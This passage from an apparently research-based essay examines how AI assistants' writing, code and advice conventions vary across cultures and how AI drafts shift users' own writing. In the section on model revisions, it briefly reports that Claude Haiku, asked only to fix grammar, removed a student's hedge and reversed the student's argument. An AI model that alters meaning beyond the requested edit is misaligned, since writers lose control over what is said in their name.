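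Claude often used no headings or bold type, while the other four assistants used them more. In numbered lists, ChatGPT tended to bold each item's key phrase, while Claude left the items plain. These differences seem to arise mainly in later training. The finished versions of four smaller models could be identified from their Markdown alone 77.7% of the time, but their base versions only 38.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the base models were continuing web pages rather than answering questions, so they had less reason to use lists.

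Layout can also change between versions of the same model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares a model's preview version with its stable release. The preview used more tables, headings and lists, while the stable version tended towards continuous prose. A claim that "AI writes in bullet points" may be out of date by the next release.

The order of the parts seems more uniform than the layout. In *Argument Collapse*, essays by models from five companies, two of them Chinese, shared the same overall structure. Models from different companies also share smaller habits. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 argumentative essays by experts, 75 by other writers and 75 by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models grouped phrases in threes nearly twice as often as the experts, and the human writers asked more than twice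 as many rhetorical questions as the models.

Models learn from other models as well as from people, so the conventions that different companies' models share may not all come from one human culture. Sun and colleagues trained two base models from different companies on the same set of conversations with ChatGPT. A program could tell the two models' answers apart 96.5% of the time before this training and 59.8% of the time afterwards, which is not far above chance. They also trained a program on answers from every model except Grok, and it attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. The experiment doesn't show why Grok's answers resemble ChatGPT's, but training on ChatGPT's output is one possible reason.

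The human samples also limit the conclusions. Bakhshi took the expert essays from publications such as *Aeon*, *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian*, whose writers don't have to take a clear position or acknowledge a counterargument, but the prompt told the models to do both. The comparison can show that the models, like most people, write differently from accomplished essayists. To find out whether the models' structure comes from classrooms or offices, researchers would have to add school essays and memos, preferably from several countries, and see which of them the models resemble most.

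### Code

It is much easier to tell whose conventions an assistant follows in code than in a condolence letter, because programmers have written down many of their conventions and there is no comparable guide to where a letter's main point belongs. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and two colleagues set out the main style rules for that language in a 2001 document called PEP 8. Under those rules, function names are in lower case with underscores, such as `total_price`, while Java's traditional rules call for `totalPrice`. An assistant that uses the first form in Python and the second in Java is following two different communities, and anyone can check this against their published guides.

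Shared style also has a stronger justification in code than in prose, because differences in style cause programmers problems that they don't cause people writing letters. To a computer, `total_price` and `totalPrice` are two different names, so a programmer who misremembers which one a colleague chose will break the program. Teams also compare versions of a file line by line, and if two people indent differently, the important changes get lost among hundreds of indentation changes. The Go language comes with a program, gofmt, that lays out everyone's code in the same way.

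Code conventions still vary between projects, so an assistant editing code, as with prose, should follow the existing style over its default. The Linux kernel's guide requires indents eight characters wide, while the GNU project uses two. PEP 8 ranks consistency within a project above consistency with PEP 8 itself. An assistant that adds snake-case names to an old Python project full of names like `totalPrice` therefore violates PEP 8, even though the guide recommends snake case.

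Trends in public code are hard to interpret. If Python projects on GitHub have moved towards snake case since 2023, assistants could be the reason, since a model that has learned the standard rules will spread them. But many programmers also use tools that automatically check their names against PEP 8, and those tools are older than the assistants. A convincing study would compare projects that adopted assistants with similar ones that did not, and look at features that the checking tools ignore, such as name length and the number of comments.

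English is the clearest cultural convention in code. Python's keywords are English words, and PEP 8 asks programmers from non-English-speaking countries to write their comments in English too, unless they are certain that only people who speak their language will ever read the code. This is practical because a Brazilian and a Korean who maintain the same open-source library need a common language, and English is the one they are most likely to share.

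The reason for using English in code doesn't apply to every program. A payroll system for a German firm has to handle the *Lohnsteuerklasse*, a tax category defined in German law. If an assistant names it `tax_class`, the firm's accountants will find it harder to match the code to the law, and a foreign programmer may never need the translation. Python has allowed names in other scripts since version 3, so a teacher in Cairo could give beginners a program with Arabic names and comments. An assistant that uses English in both cases applies a rule from large international projects to people who don't work on them.

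As with prose, the right amount of explanation in code comments depends on who is reading. The Linux guide warns programmers against explaining in comments how their code works, because the code should make that obvious. Tutorial code may have a comment on almost every line, since its readers are there to learn. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so the technical case for making them uniform is weak.

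## How advice changes with the language it is written in

Python programmers can look up their conventions in PEP 8, but nobody has written a comparable guide to advising a friend about an intrusive father-in-law, where bad form can offend. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, set out in full in 1987, explains this offence as a threat to "face", the self-image that people want others to respect. Advice can threaten face by interfering with people's freedom to choose and by implying that they couldn't have found the answer alone. Phrases such as "you might want to" soften both threats.

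### Advice between people

How much the threat matters seems to depend on the culture. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a plan by Yulia Chentsova Dutton and Erina MacGeorge to compare responses to advice in several cultures. They noted that much of the earlier research came from places that value independence, such as North America, or face and harmony, such as East Asia. They expected people to welcome advice more in cultures that value solving practical problems together, such as Russian and African American cultures. The summary contains no results, but Chentsova-Dutton and Vaughn reported in 2012 that Russians gave advice more often than Americans. If the hypothesis is right, responses to advice differ between groups of Americans who all write in English, and the differences don't follow an East-West divide.

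Cultural differences in offering support can also depend on whether the person asked for it. In *Solicitation matters*, 88.5% of American participants but 33% of Japanese participants would offer support to a distressed person who hadn't asked for it. When the person did ask, the difference disappeared. People who write to a chatbot about a problem may want advice or only to describe the problem. The bereaved user in OpenAI's example describes a situation, and the approved reply includes a list of suggestions.

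The kind of help also differs. *Cultural differences in explicit and implicit support provision* reports that European Americans gave more emotional support than Japanese participants, who gave more unspoken attentiveness. A chatbot has only text, so it can't show attentiveness by bringing dinner, as a friend could, and the closest it can come is to leave something unsaid.

People may agree more about what should come before advice. In *When Should Advice Be Given?*, Feng (2014) asked 572 American and 540 Chinese students to imagine a friend advising them about a failed exam or an underpaid job. The conversation had eleven versions, in which sympathy and questions about the problem came before the advice, after it or not at all. Both groups preferred advice that followed sympathy and questions. On a seven-point scale, advice scored 5.74 after sympathy, 5.49 before it and 5.15 without it.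 Feng had derived the best order, sympathy first and then questions, partly from research on counselling.

Feng also concluded that Americans valued this preparation slightly more, but the figures hardly support that. The Americans rated advice that came with sympathy 0.40 points higher than the Chinese students did, but they rated the advice in general 0.47 points higher, so they may simply have given higher marks. The friend's advice was also tactful in every version, so the experiment can't show whether either group would have preferred blunter advice.

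### The template and its professional sources

Assistants often answer a personal problem by acknowledging the feeling, listing options, supplying words to say and suggesting a professional. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, measured much of this template. They divided replies to Reddit posts by people seeking support into ten "tactics", gave each tactic a letter, and searched the sequences of letters for patterns. The pattern that fitted the models best begins like this:

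X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

A question mark means a part is optional, a plus sign means it can repeat, and brackets allow any of the letters inside them. A reply may open with an expression of feeling (X), such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then paraphrases the problem (P), validates the person's feelings (V) and perhaps adds encouragement (E), before turning to advice (A), information (I) or more paraphrase. Longer versions of the pattern add more rounds of reassurance and advice.

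The full pattern matched 83% to 90% of replies by three models, but only 40% of replies by hired writers with a background in psychology. In a second test with newer models, it matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of popular Reddit comments. The models came from American and Chinese companies, so the template isn't unique to American developers. A reply can match the pattern without containing advice, because information or a paraphrase can fill the same slot. In the second test, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave advice in only about 55% of their replies.

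One reply was to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. The model expressed sympathy, called the person's passion for the game understandable, and gave a numbered list of six strategies with bold titles, ending with seeing a therapist or counsellor. Long lists like this seem to be common. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a paper on support after verbal harassment, models offered 5.6 coping strategies per reply, while human supporters offered 1.3.

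The models left out some things that people do. In the first test, they never described an experience of their own, while 17% of the hired writers did. In the second, 68% of the Reddit commenters did. The models also asked questions in at most 11% of their replies. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) found that models turned to solutions before exploring a caregiver's situation, although crisis support is supposed to begin with listening. The caregivers in that study were simulated, and a model did the scoring.

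The template therefore looks like a mixture of professional conventions. Counsellors acknowledge feelings first, but they also ask questions, and Feng's students preferred advisers who did. An advice columnist can't ask questions, because she has one letter and prints one reply. Self-help books set out named strategies for readers the author will never meet, and coaches end with goals and next steps. An assistant could ask questions, but it more often answers without asking, as a columnist does. These comparisons are interpretations, and nobody has traced the template to any of the four professions.

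In *The pragmatics of advice giving*, DeCapua and Dunham had native and non-native speakers of American English answer letters modelled on those in advice columns, and their replies differed even though the form was the same. The *Introduction* to the collection *Advice in Discourse* quotes a researcher's argument that the details of advice follow from the institution in which people give it. A chatbot has no such institution, and each user may imagine a different one.

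The template's assumptions are also a matter of interpretation. A list of options seems to assume that the person asking will choose alone, not with a spouse or parents. A script assumes that raising a grievance with the person who caused it is healthy and safe. The advice to see a therapist assumes that one is available and affordable, and that seeing one brings no shame.

The evidence on the first of these assumptions is indirect. *Are the motivational effects of autonomy-supportive conditions universal?* reports that instructions supporting autonomy raised motivation among American corporate professionals and lowered it among Indian ones. The experiment measured motivation, not responses to advice, so it is only weak evidence that "the decision is yours" might not encourage everyone. The evidence about therapists is weaker. In *Cultural Differences in Professional Help Seeking*, Americans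 reported seeking support slightly more than Japanese participants did, but the questions behind that result were about support from other people in general.

### Writing in Korean, or as a Korean speaker

An assistant that follows local conventions might advise differently in Korean than in English. A common shortcut for getting such differences is to tell the model, in English, to answer as a native speaker of the other language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested whether this shortcut gives the same advice as having the model answer in that language.

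The study used 600 questions from Interpersonal Skills Stack Exchange, an English-language forum, with 150 each on work, friends, relationships and family. A translation program translated them into twelve other languages: Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Arabic, Persian, Turkish, German, Dutch, Swedish, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Eight models answered, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and several versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. On the native-language route, a model read and answered the question in Korean, for example, and then translated its answer into English. On the persona route, it read the English question after the line "You are a native Korean speaker" and answered in English. Each model also answered the original questions in English without a persona.

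Won and Hu used a word-counting program to look for features of the answers such as positive tone and references to other people. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for directness, formality, emotional expressiveness, concreteness and "social attunement", meaning attention to feelings and relationships. It also rated eight kinds of practical guidance, such as planning steps, anticipating consequences and seeing a problem differently. The eight kinds come from a taxonomy that researchers use to describe programmes for changing people's behaviour.

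In a separate task, the models had to choose one of three actions for each dilemma. Confrontation meant raising the issue directly with the other person or an authority. Disengagement meant reducing or avoiding contact, and redirection meant a less direct approach, such as finding a mediator or a compromise.

One question is about a boyfriend who responds to all feedback with "I didn't mean to". In Korean, GPT-5.5 wrote a script in which the user accepts his excuse, explains that the problem is the effect of what he did, and hopes he won't hear this "as an attack". Under the Korean persona, it wrote a script in which the user demands that he take responsibility and warns that otherwise "we're not solving anything". GPT-4o gave the Korean answer 5 for social attunement and the persona answer 3. When GPT-5.5 had to choose an action, it chose redirection in Korean and confrontation under the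 persona. Yet in both scripts the user tells the boyfriend plainly how his behaviour feels, so even the gentler one rests on the assumption that speaking up is right.

The table gives averages across the twelve languages and eight models. It includes two extra routes that Won and Hu used to separate possible causes. Attunement and guidance scores are in standardised units, with the English answers set at zero. The last three columns are percentages of choices.

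| Route | Social attunement | Practical guidance | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English question and answer | 0 | 0 | 34.1 | 52.0 | 13.9 |
| Question translated and back again, English answer | −0.07 | −0.09 | 35.4 | 50.3 | 14.3 |
| Question in other language, English answer | −0.12 | −0.32 | 30.1 | 54.6 | 15.3 |
| Native-language route | −0.38 | −0.54 | 28.8 | 57.6 | 13.5 |
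| Persona route | −0.59 | −0.98 | 32.3 | 53.4 | 14.3 |

The persona answers sounded friendlier than the native-language ones, with more positive words and more expressions of support and belonging. But they were less concrete, focused less on the relationship and gave less help with working out what to do. Models also chose confrontation more often with the persona than in the native language. Plain English produced the most confrontation of the three main routes, so the persona seems to keep a model closer to how it answers in English rather than make it even more confrontational.

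Translating the questions into another language and back made little difference, so translation errors probably don't explain the results. When the models were asked in another language but answered in English, the share of answers recommending confrontation fell to 30.1%, most of the way to the native-language figure. Much of the change in recommended action therefore seems to come from the language of the question.

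The averages combine very different rates across languages and models. In the three East Asian languages, models chose confrontation 23% of the time on the native-language route and 28% with the persona. In German, Dutch and Swedish, the figures were 34.1% and 37%, so the persona rate did exceed the plain English rate in those languages. The choice of model mattered more than either the language or the route. On the native-language route, one version of Gemma chose confrontation 18.7% of the time and another 46.3%.

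The two strongest models also depart from part of the pattern. GPT-5.5 was on average more socially attuned with a persona than in the native language (−0.26 against −0.71), the reverse of the Korean example, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly the same either way. But both chose confrontation more often with the persona (30.4% against 19.3% for Claude, 36.8% against 29.4% for GPT-5.5). The difference in recommended action may therefore last longer than the difference in style as models improve.

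### By whose standard

English answers scored highest for both social attunement and practical guidance. The models may advise less well in other languages, or the scales may give higher scores for what English-language counselling and coaching value, such as explicit attention to feelings and a plan with steps. An adviser who hints at a solution and trusts the reader to see it, as Hinds thought Japanese writers do, would score badly on most of these scales.

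The answers were also scored in English, after each model had translated its own. Most of the politeness marking in Korean and Japanese disappears in translation, so the scores for formality are especially doubtful. Won and Hu checked the translated questions by repeating their analysis on the 56% that were most faithful when translated back into English, and the main results held. The results also mostly held with other wordings of the persona and with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5. None of these checks covers the translation of the answers.

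The dilemmas come from an English-language site. Won and Hu left out questions tagged with a particular country, but they acknowledge that Western assumptions may remain. For example, one person asks how to get a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced. The person assumes that his visits are an intrusion and that the remedy is to ask him to stop. Someone whose relatives come and go freely would be unlikely to ask this.

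The origin of some of the advice is hard to identify for the same reason. A German answer and a Dutch one, both from the native-language route, recommend "I" statements, such as "I feel stressed when our plans change", a technique the American psychologist Thomas Gordon popularised in his books for parents. This might reflect American influence on the models' German, but Gordon's work has been available in German since the 1970s, so a German counsellor could give the same advice. The prompts also told the models to give only a direct answer, without explanation, so the answers can't show how fully assistants apply their usual template in each language.

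No speakers of the twelve languages judged the answers. Won and Hu describe their results as evidence about how models respond to different prompts, not about what any community wants. They leave open whether advice written in a language or advice given through a native-speaker persona comes closer to real speakers. The persona is a crude stand-in, since "a native Korean speaker" could be a teenager in Busan or a retired judge in Seoul. Their study shows that researchers can't substitute the persona for advice written in Korean.

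### Advice that local psychologists reviewed

A study in Bangladesh, *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a local judgment. It collected 625 real cases in Bangla from Facebook posts, student questionnaires and a television advice programme. Two licensed Bangladeshi psychologists wrote 188 of the replies to these cases, and GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. The models received examples of the psychologists' work, along with instructions to consider religion, family relationships and social expectations.

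All three models scored lowest on cultural appropriateness, averaging between 3.6 and 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for the psychologists. The psychologists scored lowest on it too, so the judge may have marked it more severely, but the gap between the psychologists and the models was also widest there. In cases of self-destructive thoughts, the models scored between 3.1 and 3.7 and the psychologists scored 4.8.

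Another model, Grok 4, gave these scores. The psychologists reviewed the replies that Grok had accepted and supervised the editing of weaker ones, but they didn't produce the published averages. The psychologists and the models also answered different cases. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that a culturally worded instruction is enough, even with local examples, but it doesn't show how Bangladeshi readers would rate the advice.

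According to Faria and colleagues, the psychologists' own replies, written in Bangla by people who practise in Bangladesh, validated the person's feelings, offered practical ways of coping, and encouraged professional help where necessary. These features make up most of an assistant's usual template, so that part of it may belong to psychologists as a profession more than to America or any other country. Someone in Dhaka who would normally take a family quarrel to an aunt or an imam might still find this approach foreign.

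## Experiments on people who write with AI drafts

People can ignore advice that feels foreign, but when they send an email that an assistant drafted, they send its writing conventions under their own name. Several research teams have run experiments to measure how much of an assistant's style ends up in what people submit, and a few have checked whether any of it persists in people's later writing.

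### Short suggestions in India and the United States

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers gave 65 randomly chosen participants suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey after the cursor, up to ten words at a time. Participants could press tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing.

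On average, the Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions per task and the Americans 19%. Accepted text made up 53% of the Indians' writing and 42% of the Americans'. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas.

The evidence that Indians gained less from suggestions than Americans is weak. Suggestions cut the average time per task by 35% for Indians (from 278 to 180 seconds) and by 30% for Americans (from 232 to 161), and these savings were not significantly different. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that Americans benefited more, because they gained more speed per accepted suggestion. But this measure divides each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, so it is lower for anyone who accepts many. The researchers tried to allow for this by leaving out essays with more than seven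 accepted suggestions. Indians also changed or deleted an accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, against 59.4% for Americans, but they had accepted more suggestions.

The evidence of a move towards American writing is better. The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar wording and content. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic averaged 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find out which group's writing had shifted, they compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unaided ones. The suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12.

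They also trained a program to guess the writer's country. It was right for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of assisted ones. For the leave emails alone, which don't mention favourite foods or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, although this test covered only 118 emails. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

About half of each assisted Indian text was GPT-4o's own wording, so some of the convergence is similarity between passages GPT-4o wrote. The researchers had logs that distinguished typed characters from accepted ones, but they didn't report whether the typed parts had also become more American. Their measures also combine content with style, and none isolates the order in which a writer presents things.

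People's willingness to accept suggestions can change quickly. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, adapted the experiment for 149 Indians and Americans. Indians again relied more on the AI, which supplied 44% of their text and 18% of the Americans'. One group first saw a chart of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to survey questions about topics such as religion and family. The AI supplied 24% of that group's text, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart. Two other groups answered the same questions themselves before seeing a chart, and their smaller reductions were not statistically significant. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so the chart may have worked mainly by reminding people to be careful.

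### Complete drafts in Japan and the United States

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested whole drafts instead of short suggestions. They analysed emails by 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, each writing in their own language to an imaginary supervisor they had known for years. The three situations were asking for last-minute leave to attend a friend's wedding, objecting to a mid-project change of method, and turning down a new assignment. Everyone wrote the first email unaided. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get a draft, which they could edit or ignore. One draft was "low-context" and the other "high-context", in Edward Hall's terms, and the researchers varied which came first.

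The researchers scored each email by counting markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. These included hedges such as "might", apologies, thanks, offers of an easy way to decline, and requests phrased as "would it be possible to". As expected, the Japanese participants' unaided emails contained more markers than the Americans' did, mainly because of apologies, polite requests and words like "sincerely".

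The table shows how the number of markers changed from each group's unaided emails, and how much of the final text came from the draft.

| Writers and draft | Change in markers per 100 words | Share of final email taken from draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, low-context | −3.70 | 87% |
| Japanese, high-context | +0.23 | 90% |
| American, low-context | −0.53 | 95% |
| American, high-context | +4.90 | 94% |

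Both groups' emails changed far more when the draft didn't match their usual style. The Japanese-style draft changed Americans' emails at least as much as the American-style draft changed Japanese participants' emails, so the effect isn't limited to Western conventions displacing others.

Hall's labels fit these drafts loosely, because an apology or a hedge is explicit and doesn't depend on shared knowledge. The experiment mostly concerns politeness and hardly tests the order of an email. Both leave drafts make the request in the second sentence, one after a greeting and the other after an apology, and both refusal drafts give the reasons before the refusal. Kong's Hong Kong and English letters, by contrast, differ in where the main point comes.

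### Acceptance or persuasion

Sakai and colleagues interpret the larger shifts as a sign that mismatched drafts have more influence. But people who keep nine-tenths of any draft will produce the same pattern without being influenced in any deeper sense. If the words they add are in their usual style, then

change in markers = share kept × (draft's markers − writer's usual markers).

Suppose one writer normally uses 10 markers per 100 words and another uses 6. Both receive one draft at each rate, keep 90% of each, and write the rest in their usual style. A draft that matches a writer's usual rate leaves their score unchanged. The 6-marker draft lowers the first writer's score by 3.6, and the 10-marker draft raises the second writer's by 3.6. The mismatched draft has a larger effect because it starts further from the writer's usual rate, even though both writers keep the same share of every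 draft.

The researchers' statistical model fits this explanation. For each additional marker in a person's unaided email, the change score was 0.93 lower, so two people whose unaided emails differed by 10 markers would be expected to submit assisted emails that differed by only 0.7. Simple acceptance at 90% would give 0.9 instead of 0.93. Some of this match may be due to measurement error, because one email about a different situation is only a rough guide to a person's habits, and a noisy baseline pushes the figure towards 1.

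Japanese participants kept slightly less of the mismatched draft, and 49% of them said the matching draft felt more natural, while 19% chose the mismatched one. Among Americans, 30% found the matching draft more natural, 22% chose the mismatched one, and 40% found both equally natural. Many participants apparently didn't notice the mismatch or didn't mind it. One American objected to the supervisor's plan in an email that began "Thank you for your hard work", a literal translation of a Japanese office greeting that sounds odd in English from a subordinate.

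The experiment shows that the drafts caused the changes. The same people's emails changed in opposite directions depending on the draft, which tiredness or practice can't explain. A supervisor gets an email with the draft's conventions whether the writer was persuaded or just pressed a button. That difference matters for what the writer does next time, which the experiment can't show because participants always wrote the unaided email first.

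Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of copied text from a model's influence on what people write themselves. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), the same people wrote essays alone, with GPT-3 and with InstructGPT. On eight of ten topics, essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written alone. The added similarity came mainly from the model's text, while the text people typed themselves was as varied as when they wrote alone.

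Two later papers offer evidence that AI suggestions can also affect what people type themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that topics the AI suggested tended to appear in the final essays even after the researchers accounted for directly accepted text. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), answers written with an AI suggestion resembled it more closely in wording, structure and sentiment than answers written without AI did. The effect was strongest when the suggestion was a complete answer rather than an outline. Of these results, this one comes closest to testing form, and it suggests that an assistant could leave people more of their own structure by offering less complete text.

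### When people choose how much to delegate

In ordinary use, people can choose not to open an AI draft. Sakai and colleagues analysed only participants who had opened both drafts, which included 97% of the Japanese but only 64% of the Americans. Some Americans who never opened one said they wanted to sound genuine or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The measured effect on Americans therefore leaves out many of those least inclined to use a draft.

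In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of these, 28 didn't use it or used it only lightly, for instance to look something up or get comments. Their essays resembled those of the 45 people without access, and the two groups rated their own work similarly.

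The other 27 had the model write much of the text. Compared with people who had no access to the model, they were 68.9% more likely to submit an essay that took neither side. Their essays contained about half as many pronouns, which suggests fewer arguments from personal experience. They also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

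Participants were randomly given access to the model, but those with access chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more likely to let the model write for them, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but it would measure the effect of access rather than heavy use.

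A second part of the study avoids self-selection by having three models revise the first drafts of 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each draft already had an expert's comments and the student's own revision. The students' revisions usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. One student had written that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars, because the perks didn't outweigh the cons. When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, writing that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

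Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models change what people mean. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports instead that models' rewrites reduced the variety of style but preserved the content. The disagreement may come partly from measurement, because Abdulhai and colleagues relied heavily on embeddings, which also vary with wording. Part of the shift they call semantic may therefore be stylistic. The reversed reason is a clear change of meaning, but it is only one example. The students also had no chance to reject the edits, as a careful writer would have.

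### After the tool is gone

If a style has become a habit, it should appear when people write without the assistant. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested this with 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. A randomly chosen group could use AI. A week later, everyone wrote another essay on the same topic without it.

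In the first session, AI access raised the share of text that a detection program classified as machine-written by 22.2 percentage points. In the second session, a week later, the difference was 0.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The essays of students with AI access were no more alike than the others in either session. Graders rated their organisation 0.31 standard deviations higher in the first session, but only 0.15 higher in the second, which was not statistically significant. Their advantage in style and clarity lasted, at 0.27 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes attribute this lasting advantage to a better understanding of the topic.

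This is evidence against a lasting effect of one short session, but it is a weak test of daily use. Most of the students who used AI wanted explanations, and only 29% of those with access used it to draft text. Someone who sends ten AI-assisted emails a day for a year gets far more exposure to a format than a student does in one session.

In a longer but smaller experiment, one effect did last. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, had 61 students do creative tasks every day for a week, and about half of them used ChatGPT on the middle five days. A month later, the students thought of new uses for a sponge without help. The former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33 in the other group. This result concerns ideas, not the form of a text, and the follow-up was a single task. To learn whether people keep using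 an assistant's formats, researchers would need to collect emails written without help before and after months of assisted writing, ideally with the assistant's style assigned at random.

### Ordinary use and the people who read the results

Sakai and colleagues had three models write drafts for nine situations from both English and Japanese prompts and kept the pairs that differed most, so the shifts they measured are probably larger than most people would experience. All the low-context drafts came from English prompts and all the high-context ones from Japanese prompts, before translation. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese is therefore less likely to get a mismatched, low-context one. Across all 54 drafts, those from Japanese prompts averaged 10.48 markers per 100 words and those from English prompts 7.75. But the model mattered about as much as the language. GPT-5.5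 averaged 8.08 markers when prompted in Japanese, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash in English.

Published writing gives some idea of what happens outside experiments, though causes are harder to identify there. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained a program to guess authors' native languages from the abstracts of computational linguistics papers. It was right 72.8% of the time for papers published up to 2015, 65.0% for 2016 to 2022, and 63.3% for 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT could have had much effect, around the time machine translation improved sharply. The researchers inferred native languages from names and affiliations, so some labels may be wrong.

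When models rewrote the abstracts, the program's performance fell by more than it had between periods. This drop is an upper limit, since real authors don't have a model rewrite everything. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) found that native and non-native English speakers who used GPT both moved towards its style, so the change isn't only due to non-native speakers adopting native conventions.

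A change of form can also affect a genre's function. Abdulhai and colleagues compared peer reviews of about 9,000 papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review classified as human-written and one classified as machine-written. The machine-written reviews gave scores about one point higher on average, and focused less on clarity and significance and more on matters such as reproducibility. Differences between papers can't explain the gap because both reviews were of the same paper, but reviewers who delegate the writing to AI may also differ from those who don't.

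Much less is known about how recipients react to assisted writing. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises an email study by a different group, also led by a Liu, in which readers trusted writers less after learning that AI had been involved. What readers said about AI didn't always match how they reacted to the emails. The study concerns the effect of knowing that AI was involved, but a supervisor in Osaka may know only that an employee has stopped apologising. Sakai and colleagues' participants never sent their emails, so the experiment can't show whether such a supervisor would be offended, assume the employee was in a hurry, or welcome a shorter message.

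## What users and readers in different countries prefer and understand

Readers can prefer one format and learn more from another. In *Japanese readers' comprehension of and preferences for inductively versus deductively organized text*, Fukuoka and Spyridakis (2000) gave Japanese readers explanatory texts that stated their thesis either before or after the supporting material. The readers recalled more when the thesis came late, but their preferences were less clear. Researchers therefore need to measure separately which format people prefer from an assistant, using surveys or votes, and which format helps them most, using comprehension tests.

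### What people say they want

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. The most common request was for truthfulness (49%), followed by friendliness (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and safety (21%), so the study mostly measured preferences about content and tone.

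Its coding scheme left out specific requests for brevity or language style, but three of its categories relate to how answers are written. About 19% of respondents wanted answers that were easy to understand, which for some meant concise. Another 18% wanted prudence, which included asking clarifying questions and considering several viewpoints. And 18% objected to an AI that tries to influence its users, some because they wanted to make their own decisions. An answer that opens with "Replace it" might annoy the people who wanted to decide for themselves, although others in that group were thinking of political bias.

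The best-known survey of preferences across countries measured preferences about content. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers to each in a local language. Two of the answers reflected opposite ends of a scale of values, such as religion and tradition versus reason and social change, or economic and physical security versus individual autonomy. A third balanced the two ends, and the fourth was Llama 3.3's default answer.

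In all five countries, people's choices spread widely around the balanced middle. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in English. Nearly all the models' scores fell in one corner, favouring reason over tradition and autonomy over security. Only 41% of the people surveyed had scores within the models' range. For example, two replies to a user struggling with a loss could have the same length, order and layout, but one invokes the user's faith while the other says that healing takes time.

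The study found that a model's answers to the same prompt often vary too little to show what people prefer, a problem that applies equally to format. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer that favoured tradition, or none that favoured security. Likewise, if every answer puts the verdict first, people's votes can't show whether anyone would rather have it last. Asking one model for four answers with "diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. But they asked only for diverse values, so the answers may still share a format.

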